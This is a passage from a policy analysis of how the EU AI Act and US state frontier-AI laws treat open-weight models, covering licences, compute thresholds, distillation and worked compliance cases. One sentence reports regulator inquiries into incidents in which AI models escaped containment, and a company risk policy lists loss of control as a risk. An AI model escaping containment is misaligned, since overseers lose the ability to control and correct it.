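"Open-washing" means marketing a model as open while withholding much of what would make it open. To measure it, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined 45 text and text-to-image models whose makers called them open. They used public evidence to assess each model on 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, scientific papers and technical documentation. Liesenfeld (2024), in *Towards meaningful open AI*, summarises the main result as "Open-washing is widespread." Many of the developers published weights but little about how they had trained the model.

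*MusGO* (2025) applies a similar method to 16 models that generate music. The source code was fully available for eight models, partly available for two and unavailable for six, whose weights were also withheld. Developers disclosed at least part of the training procedure for all 16 models and the full procedure for 11, so they described their training more often than they released their code. The sample is small and includes models with no public weights, so these proportions don't carry over to open-weight language models.

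The European Open Source AI Index continues Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's work as a public database. It has published criticism of individual releases on its news pages since Liesenfeld's *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (2024). In December 2025 the index judged that the Mistral 3 family would help European users keep control of their data but set no new standard for openness. Mistral released the family under Apache 2.0, which passes the EU licence test.

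Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would prefer lawmakers to use a graded measure too. In the forum discussion about training data, they warned that a definition based on licences gives corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point". The warning is fair, but a developer has to know before release whether it owes a duty, and it cannot tell that from a score of 61 out of 100. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum for each of several dimensions. The EU does this to a small extent by requiring usage information as well as a licence.

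Licence labels can also be unreliable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. In 28,724 of them, all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or similar permissive label. The study then used software to check each repository for the licence text and a copyright notice. Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications.

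Most of these omissions are probably careless rather than deceptive. Jewitt and colleagues argue that they can still leave users without clear permission, because the missing licence text contains the permission and its conditions. A developer is less likely to lose the EU exemption over the missing text. The Commission describes a licence as permission granted under specified terms, and a label that names Apache 2.0 arguably specifies them well enough.

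A model's label can also conflict with the licence of the model it was built on. Suppose someone fine-tunes a Llama model and publishes the result as Apache 2.0. The new label does not remove Meta's conditions, so anyone who relies on it could break Meta's licence without knowing it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists such cases as a source of severe legal uncertainty.

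### Why the exemption rewards claims of openness

Companies had reputational reasons to call their models open long before the AI Act. Google marketed its language model BERT as open source in 2018, a label the European Open Source AI Index later disapproved of. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the Act's exemption adds a legal advantage to the reputational one. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify and need not seek approval or notify anyone, so a false claim may go unnoticed until the AI Office asks for documentation that the developer never wrote.

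Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, consider how companies might comply with the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. A company could withhold documentation or parts of the technology, or limit access through restrictive licences and sign-up forms. It could also release a model without the safety classifiers that businesses need to deploy it, or one that hardly anyone can afford to run.

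This analysis came out a month before the Commission's guidelines, which have made some of these tactics harder. Restrictive licences now disqualify a model, as do sign-up forms that collect personal data for commercial use. But a developer can still qualify with a model that few people could run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and under an MIT licence that size would not disqualify the model. The guidelines also don't prevent what Yew and colleagues call "AI dumping", in which a large company gives a model away to the disadvantage of weaker rivals, because a free release with optional paid services passes the monetisation test.

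The financial incentive is hard to estimate. Yew and colleagues cite figures of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems and models into compliance with the Act, but the exemption lifts only three of the Act's duties. For a large company, the saving is probably too small to justify giving away a valuable model. It could matter more to a company that already plans to publish its weights and is choosing between Apache 2.0 and a licence with commercial limits. The exemption then encourages the more open licence, as legislators wanted, but gives the company no reason to publish its data.

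We have little direct evidence of how developers use the exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found only 1,394 with relevant discussion of the AI Act. Most of these had a short statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, and only nine claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. The researchers suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption without saying so, and they doubt that all of them qualify. Silence is weak evidence of reliance, since a publisher who never mentions the Act may instead have no duties under it or may never have heard of it.

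## When systemic risk cancels the exemption

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption even if its licence is fully open. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

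### From the threshold to the classification

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, because nobody can compare a model with its rivals before it exists. Developers reserve chips long before training begins, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run. A provider whose estimate exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows. In the notice, the provider must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. An open-weight developer can therefore learn that it will lose the exemption months before it has weights to publish.

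A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting training compute. If the same developer keeps working on a model after the main training run, even after release, the Commission still treats it as the same model. A model could therefore qualify for the exemption on release and lose it a year later because further training by its developer took it past the threshold.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its most obvious argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as architecture, size and data. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.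 The full set of duties applies while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the heavier duties end on the day it informs the provider, and the open-source exemption should become available again. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

In the Commission's view, a provider cannot avoid having its model classified as posing systemic risk by promising safeguards. A model with dangerous capabilities still poses that risk even if it has filters to contain them, and the filters count only towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. This applies to closed models too, but it matters more for open ones because users can remove their safeguards after release.

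### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability evaluations (including autonomy and access to tools), and reach.

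The criteria for reach suit closed services better than open models. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it also mentions registered end-users. A company that sells access through its own servers knows both numbers. People who download a model from a public site usually don't register with its developer, so a widely copied open model may have hardly any registered users. Download counts are a poor substitute, since an automated system can fetch the same file hundreds of times and a single download can serve a whole company. The Commission will therefore probably decide whether to designate an open model based on capability tests, which it can run itself once the weights are public.

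The provider of a model designated on these criteria must meet the heavier duties from the day the Commission informs it. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to send a required notice. The duties then apply from the day the model met the legal condition, and the provider risks a fine.

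A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still count as a systemic-risk model, even without a designation. Article 51's definition covers any model that matches the most advanced ones, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption. But the Commission's guidelines tie the duty to notify to compute. On that reading, a developer that matched the most advanced models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could owe the heavier duties without having to tell anyone. It would probably rely on the exemption until the AI Office contacted it.

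### What the provider then owes

The provider of an open model classified as posing systemic risk loses the exemption from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The technical documentation must also describe how the provider evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. The provider must:

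- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties last for the model's whole life. Publishing the weights does not end them, although it makes some of them much harder to meet.

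The provider of a qualifying open model goes directly from the lightest set of duties to the heaviest if the model's training compute rises from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

### Which open models cross the line

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives a rough estimate of training compute (C) for any model whose developer has published the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D). The table uses developers' own figures and, for mixture-of-experts models, counts only the active parameters.

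| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
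| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, 2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | more than 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10^24 | at least 94% |

Only Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many total parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and took less than a tenth of the compute to train. The rule of thumb in Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, is therefore misleading because it equates 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters or more. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters, is far below it.

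DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most interesting case because its MIT licence passes the EU licence test. The estimate of its training compute is 6% below the threshold but covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data also count, and together they could easily make up the difference. Because the permitted error is 30%, two good-faith estimates of the same training run could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

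Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but whether it crosses the systemic-risk threshold depends on how many are active. If the active share is the same as in K2, about 90 billion are active, and K3 would cross the threshold after 18.6 trillion training tokens. If only 50 billion are active, it would take 33 trillion. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both trained models on more than 30 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably above the threshold or close to it.

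The threshold has made little difference so far, however, because Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3 both have licence terms that disqualify them from the exemption anyway. A model like V4-Pro has a licence that qualifies, but its developer could lose the exemption by training the model a little more.

Outsiders can check only half of the calculation, because they can count a model's active parameters from the weights and configuration file but cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used to train it.

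### What the count leaves out

Cumulative training compute generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission lets developers leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Computation from users running the model is not training, so the total also does not reflect any ability the model gains by reasoning for longer before it answers.

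The compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material that a model has generated) counts in full, including for discarded samples. Compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other text on the internet. This seems to give an open-weight developer close to the threshold a reason to publish its synthetic data, since doing so would reduce its total. The guidelines set no deadline for making the data public.

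The largest omission is the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. When the parent belongs to another company, the exclusion has a practical reason, because the developer of the smaller "student" model may not know how much compute that company used. But the exclusion also covers companies that distil their own models, to which this reason does not apply.

Another part of the guidelines might narrow this gap. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. If it treated a company's distilled model as a later stage of the parent model's lifecycle, the distilled model would share the parent's classification regardless of its own compute. A distilled model that the company made by shrinking the parent and briefly retraining it looks more like the same model than one with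 its own large pre-training run does.

### A capable model below the line

Suppose a company trains a large closed model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly ten times the threshold, and the company notifies the Commission. It then trains a smaller model from scratch, with 40 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens:

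6 × (40 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Some of those tokens are worked solutions to programming and mathematics problems. The large model wrote 2 trillion tokens of them, and the company kept the best tenth and published none. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of the cost of training:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

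The smaller model's total is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 64% of the threshold. Including its parent's training would have raised the total to 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if the smaller model solves programming problems almost as well as its parent, the company can publish it under Apache 2.0 and rely on the exemption, unless the Commission designates it or it counts as matching the most advanced models. The treatment of synthetic data limits this somewhat, since the smaller model would have crossed the threshold if its parent had written more than 6.5 trillion tokens for it.

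These categories can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold, as with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta distilled it from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters. In this kind of distillation, the larger model predicts each next token in the smaller model's training text, and the smaller model learns to imitate those predictions. Making predictions for all 22 trillion tokens would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the threshold.

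Meta said it obtained most of the predictions while training Behemoth, so they arguably fall under the exclusion for a parent model's training. The guidelines do not specify whether such predictions otherwise count as synthetic data, so another developer that used the same method with a finished parent model could be far below the threshold or above it.

### Compute or capability as the trigger

The best argument for using compute as the measure is that developers can estimate it early from their plans, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Timing matters more for open models than for closed ones because an open release can't be reversed. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company trying to avoid regulation could make its model do badly on a benchmark, but it could hardly train a competitive model without using the compute.

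The main objection is that compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. De Gregorio warns that a rigid threshold catches inefficient or harmless models and misses efficient dangerous ones. He reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose pre-training used about a third of the compute set as the threshold. The test was multiple-choice, so the score shows that R1 knew a lot about attacks but not whether it could carry one out. Still, a regulator worried about cyberattacks would have wanted to examine R1, which the compute threshold did not flag.

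Efficient training is especially common among open-weight developers. Apart from Llama 3.1 405B, every model in the table uses a mixture-of-experts design and, by its published pre-training figures, falls below the threshold. The threshold may therefore affect developers who train inefficiently more than those with the most capable models.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. Scores depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model, and developers can train on questions similar to those in the test. Testing an open model as released may also understate what it could do after fine-tuning. De Gregorio wants policymakers to adjust the compute threshold based on demonstrated capabilities, which would require reliable public evaluations. The Commission has done some groundwork. Its Joint Research Centre published six reports in one week that bear on how the Act regulates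 general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

The Act already combines the two approaches, since compute above a threshold creates a presumption that evidence about capability can correct. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold has a strong reason to object and the evidence to do so, but the provider of a dangerous model below it has no reason to come forward, so the Commission has to find the model itself. This is a reason for the AI Office to use its limited staff to test capable open models below the threshold instead of examining every model slightly above it.

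People also disagree more fundamentally about what the class is for. The legal test is relative, and the Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. An open model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP may be well behind the leading closed models, so its provider could have a good case for rebuttal. If the class is meant for the most advanced models, the threshold is now too low. But a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network doesn't become harmless when a better one appears, and an open model, unlike a closed one, stays in circulation after its developer retires it. If the purpose is to control dangerous abilities, an absolute standard makes more sense for open models than a moving one.

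On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted its own relative standard in a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three levels for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model at the lowest level is weaker in that area than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release its weights after the applicable safety tests (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A model at the middle level at least matches the best open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier. Releasing it requires further risk analysis, strict mitigation and approval from an internal ethics committee. At the top level, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient safety margin.

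Under the EU definition, DeepSeek could argue that a middle-level model has no high-impact capabilities because better closed models exist. DeepSeek's own policy requires extra care with such a model, since releasing it would give everyone a copy of something previously available only through companies' servers. That is a better baseline for open releases than the Act's, but each release raises it for the next one, so a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous public model without any single step looking large. The policy is also voluntary, and DeepSeek applies it to itself.

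### Enforcement by December 2026

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated an open model or changed the threshold. Article 52(6), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. Open-weight developers therefore cannot look up how the Commission has treated similar models, and companies that build on an open model cannot check whether its developer has lost the exemption.

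The AI Office must nevertheless have a working list. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, who represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so it is unclear whether they included any open-weight developer.

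Later requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned incidents in which models had escaped containment. The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of the 23 November meeting mentions no alert about any particular model.

Some critics doubt that the AI Office could detect a false compute figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories say that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. For a developer at 94% of the threshold, how carefully it counts compute could decide whether it owes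 the heavier duties.

The European Commission can change the threshold or add other criteria through a delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. It has named both as options, but Parliament and the Council would have at least three months to object. If the threshold rose to 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53, the presumption would no longer cover any model in the table, including Llama 3.1 405B. Even if the Commission adopted such a change in December 2026, it would normally not take effect before March 2027, so developers planning a training run this winter still have to use the 10^25 threshold.

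## Why California's SB 53 and similar state laws have no open-source exemption

SB 53 applies the same rules to open and closed models, but it covers very few developers. California chose this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Open-source groups had criticised SB 1047 because several of its duties seemed to require control over published copies of a model.

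### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

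Critics called the shutdown duty a kill switch. It would have ruled out publishing weights if it had covered copies on other people's computers. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the senator replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this clear. One amendment, which *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces, limited a shutdown to machines in the "custody, control, or possession" of a developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The later text covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controls, so the developer of an open model could have complied by turning off its own copies.

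SB 1047 also had to settle who was responsible for a model after someone else fine-tuned it. An earlier draft made fine-tuners responsible only if they used at least a quarter of the original training compute, so they had to know the original amount. The version that the California Assembly analysed used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead. In August 2024 Wiener added a cost threshold of $10 million, which no agency could change. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that fine-tuners would count only their own compute, because an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release.

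These limits were high. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the compute limit works out to about 50 trillion tokens of fine-tuning data:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 100 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^13

Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3-235B on 36 trillion tokens. Almost nobody who fine-tuned an open model would have had duties under SB 1047.

The original developer, however, had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Unlike the shutdown duty, this one also covered derivatives outside the developer's control. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error, because it excluded the cheap versions that people were most likely to make. But the developer still had to test for risks from changes made after training,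 which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

For open models, this testing was a bigger obstacle than the shutdown duty, because their developers would have had to show that the models were acceptably safe without the safeguards that developers of closed models could cite.

### Objections and the veto

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open models, wrote to Wiener a week before the August amendments. They supported his goals but wanted changes to SB 1047 to protect the open-source community. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* went further, calling the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". It argued that this would also hurt safety research, since researchers need open models to study models' inner workings. After the amendments, Hyperdimensional's *SB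 1047 is Amended* still called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models".

The amendments answered the objections about shutdown and fine-tuning, but not the one about release. Supporters could reply that SB 1047 would have blocked only models that were dangerous without safeguards, and that nobody should publish those. The critics' better argument is that a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable care, so a company might keep even a harmless model on its own servers rather than risk releasing it.

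Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. The message does not mention open models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test for most of its duties.

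### How SB 53 treats a release of weights

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and lists further concessions that Wiener made while it was pending. He dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The opponents named in the committee's summary are business associations, not open-source groups.

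SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no ban on risky releases and no duties covering derivatives made by other people. Most of its remaining duties are to publish and report information, which developers of open models can do as easily as anyone else. SB 53 probably has no open-source exemption because Wiener had already removed the duties that open developers most needed to be exempt from.

The law covers open releases through its definition of "deploy". The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Offering a closed service is deployment because it makes the model available for use. Uploading weights is clearly deployment too, whatever the licence, because it makes the model available for all four purposes. The definition excludes access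 whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can send weights to outside testers without deploying the model. A public download page is very unlikely to qualify for that exclusion.

The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A model card with this information is enough. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework.

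The framework must describe how the company considers risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. But SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which the company must keep the weights private. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for breaking the framework.

Large developers must also describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The word "unreleased" limits this duty to the period before publication for open models, so developers don't have to guard weights they have published for anyone to copy and change. The duty should continue for closed models after launch, since their weights stay unreleased. Open release therefore adds no duties under SB 53 and ends only this one, for the published weights. A separate California law does regulate licences, with a rule on revoking them when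 a licensee disables AI content labels.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". This exclusion helps open developers less than it seems to, because they can cite a chemistry textbook but not an existing open model that gives the same instructions. DeepSeek's release policy compares each new model with the best open-weight one, a baseline that California does not allow.

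### Three hard cases

A start-up might download an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $200 million, retrain it with another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for more than $10 million, and publish the result. SB 1047 would have treated the start-up as a developer with full duties. Under SB 53, the new version is still a frontier model because the count includes the original training run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and the start-up itself used less than half the threshold amount.

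The original developer must publish a new report only if it deploys a substantially modified version itself, so neither it nor the company that retrained the model has to describe the new version, even if retraining removed the safeguards described in the first report. There could also be a frontier model without a frontier developer. If one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^25, the model's total compute passes the threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. A court might attribute the original training run to the second company, but this is unlikely because the law refers to compute that "the person has used".

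Under SB 53, a small laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and releases it is a frontier developer. It must publish the short transparency report and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not have to assess the model's risks. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not seek them from the laboratory even if it published nothing. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

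A laboratory can be "small" in this sense and still have a lot of money, because the test is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sold little stays below the threshold. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a non-profit laboratory controlled by a high-revenue company would exceed it.

A company with $50 billion in revenue could release a strong open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below SB 53's compute threshold. If it has never started training a model above the threshold, it has no duties under the law. If it also has a closed model above the threshold, it needs a framework and transparency reports for that model, but not for the open one. SB 53 encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving smaller models.

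The whistleblower section of SB 53 is the exception because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of "foundation models", with no compute threshold. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore have legal protection for warning the attorney general about a smaller open model, even though the company doesn't have to report on that model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, do not exempt open models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both use California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. In all three states, making a model available for modification or copying counts as deployment, the framework covers the security of "unreleased" weights, and only large developers face penalties for missing reports and frameworks. The table shows the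 main differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that is not deployment | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model |
| Exempt institutions | None | Universities' academic research; the Empire AI consortium | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
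| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. This is the closest any of the provisions comes to an exemption for open science, but it depends on the institution rather than the model's licence. A New York university could therefore train a closed frontier model for academic research without duties under the act, while a non-profit laboratory that published everything would have to comply.

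Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, might help a developer who releases weights only for research. If the main purpose is to let others research the model, the release doesn't count as deployment and needs no transparency report. The exclusion covers only research on the model itself, not research that uses it as a tool, and a developer who let anyone download the weights would struggle to prove that research was the main purpose. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a model released under a research-only licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption.

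Illinois also defines a frontier developer slightly differently. The definitions in California and New York depend on how much compute "the person" has used. In Illinois, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The start-up that retrained someone else's open model could therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois but not in the other two states. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended this, because the same reading would also cover a student who briefly fine-tuned a large open model.

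Illinois law requires large developers to follow a published framework starting in 2028, when the annual audits begin. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements and need not give an opinion on whether the model is safe to publish. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as the model "is deployed", plus five years. For an open model, it is unclear when the five years start, because other people may go on sharing copies for decades after the developer takes down its download page. Since deployment means making the model available, the five years probably start when the developer stops offering it.

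Both New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with ownership and contact details and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty clauses for this duty apply to "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model without a current filing, but only where a filing is required. Since only large frontier developers have to file, a New York hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers should not face these penalties, even though the quoted words alone could cover it.

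### Which open-weight developers the laws catch

As of December 2026, the state laws probably don't require a transparency report for any widely used open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B reached 38% of the training-compute threshold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training reached about 9%. If Kimi K3 has 90 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 185 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold, five times as many as Qwen3-235B was trained on. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which the state laws count, so they may understate how close the newest models are to the threshold.

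Some companies that publish open weights are large frontier developers because of their closed models. OpenAI, for example, has trained closed models with more than 10^26 FLOP and has revenue far above $500 million. Its open gpt-oss models are much too small to count as frontier models, so OpenAI does not have to publish a transparency report for them.

Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so if it trained an open Qwen model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would then have to publish the full framework, to the extent that California can enforce its law against a foreign developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, not when it publishes the weights. A smaller Chinese or American laboratory that did the same would have to publish only the short report, but the duties on incidents, honest statements and whistleblowers would also apply.

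### Size filters in place of an exemption

A size threshold protects most open projects without requiring anyone to define "open". California regulators do not have to decide whether a licence that bans medical advice is still open, or whether a sign-up form counts as payment. Developers also gain nothing under SB 53 by calling a restricted model open source, as they might under the EU AI Act. A university group or volunteer project can usually tell from its budget that it is far below 10^26 FLOP. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and for small open developers the threshold does this better than the EU's partial exemption, which leaves them with copyright and training-data duties.

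Critics can make Newsom's argument against SB 1047 about SB 53 too, since it also does not cover the smaller models he warned about. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored high on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, but pre-training its base model took about 3% of the computation in California's threshold. SB 53 also has no express rule on whether the computation used to train a parent model counts toward a distilled model's total.

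The revenue test fits open models worse than the compute test does. Revenue from a closed model is a rough guide to how many people use it, because customers pay for access, but an open model can have millions of users and bring in nothing. Its developer may then avoid the duty to assess catastrophic risks even though the model is more widely used, and harder to correct, than a richer competitor's. It is fair to exempt small developers from writing a safety framework, since they may not be able to afford the work and the lawyers. But low revenue is a weak reason not to penalize them for failing to publish a short report, because a decent model card would meet that requirement.

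A lower threshold would cover more of the capable open models, but also projects that pose little risk. A state could avoid much of the added burden by requiring only the short report for models below 10^26 FLOP, or by requiring risk tests only when an open model matches the abilities of models already subject to them. Under the second option, however, small developers would have to run capability tests before they knew whether the law applied.

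SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with a first report to the Legislature due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider input from the open-source community, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. But its task is to keep "frontier model" focused on the most advanced models and "large frontier developer" on well-resourced companies, so it is more likely to recommend raising the compute threshold than lowering it to cover open models behind the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass into law. Congress could also override the state rules before that happens.

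## How US federal policy treats open models

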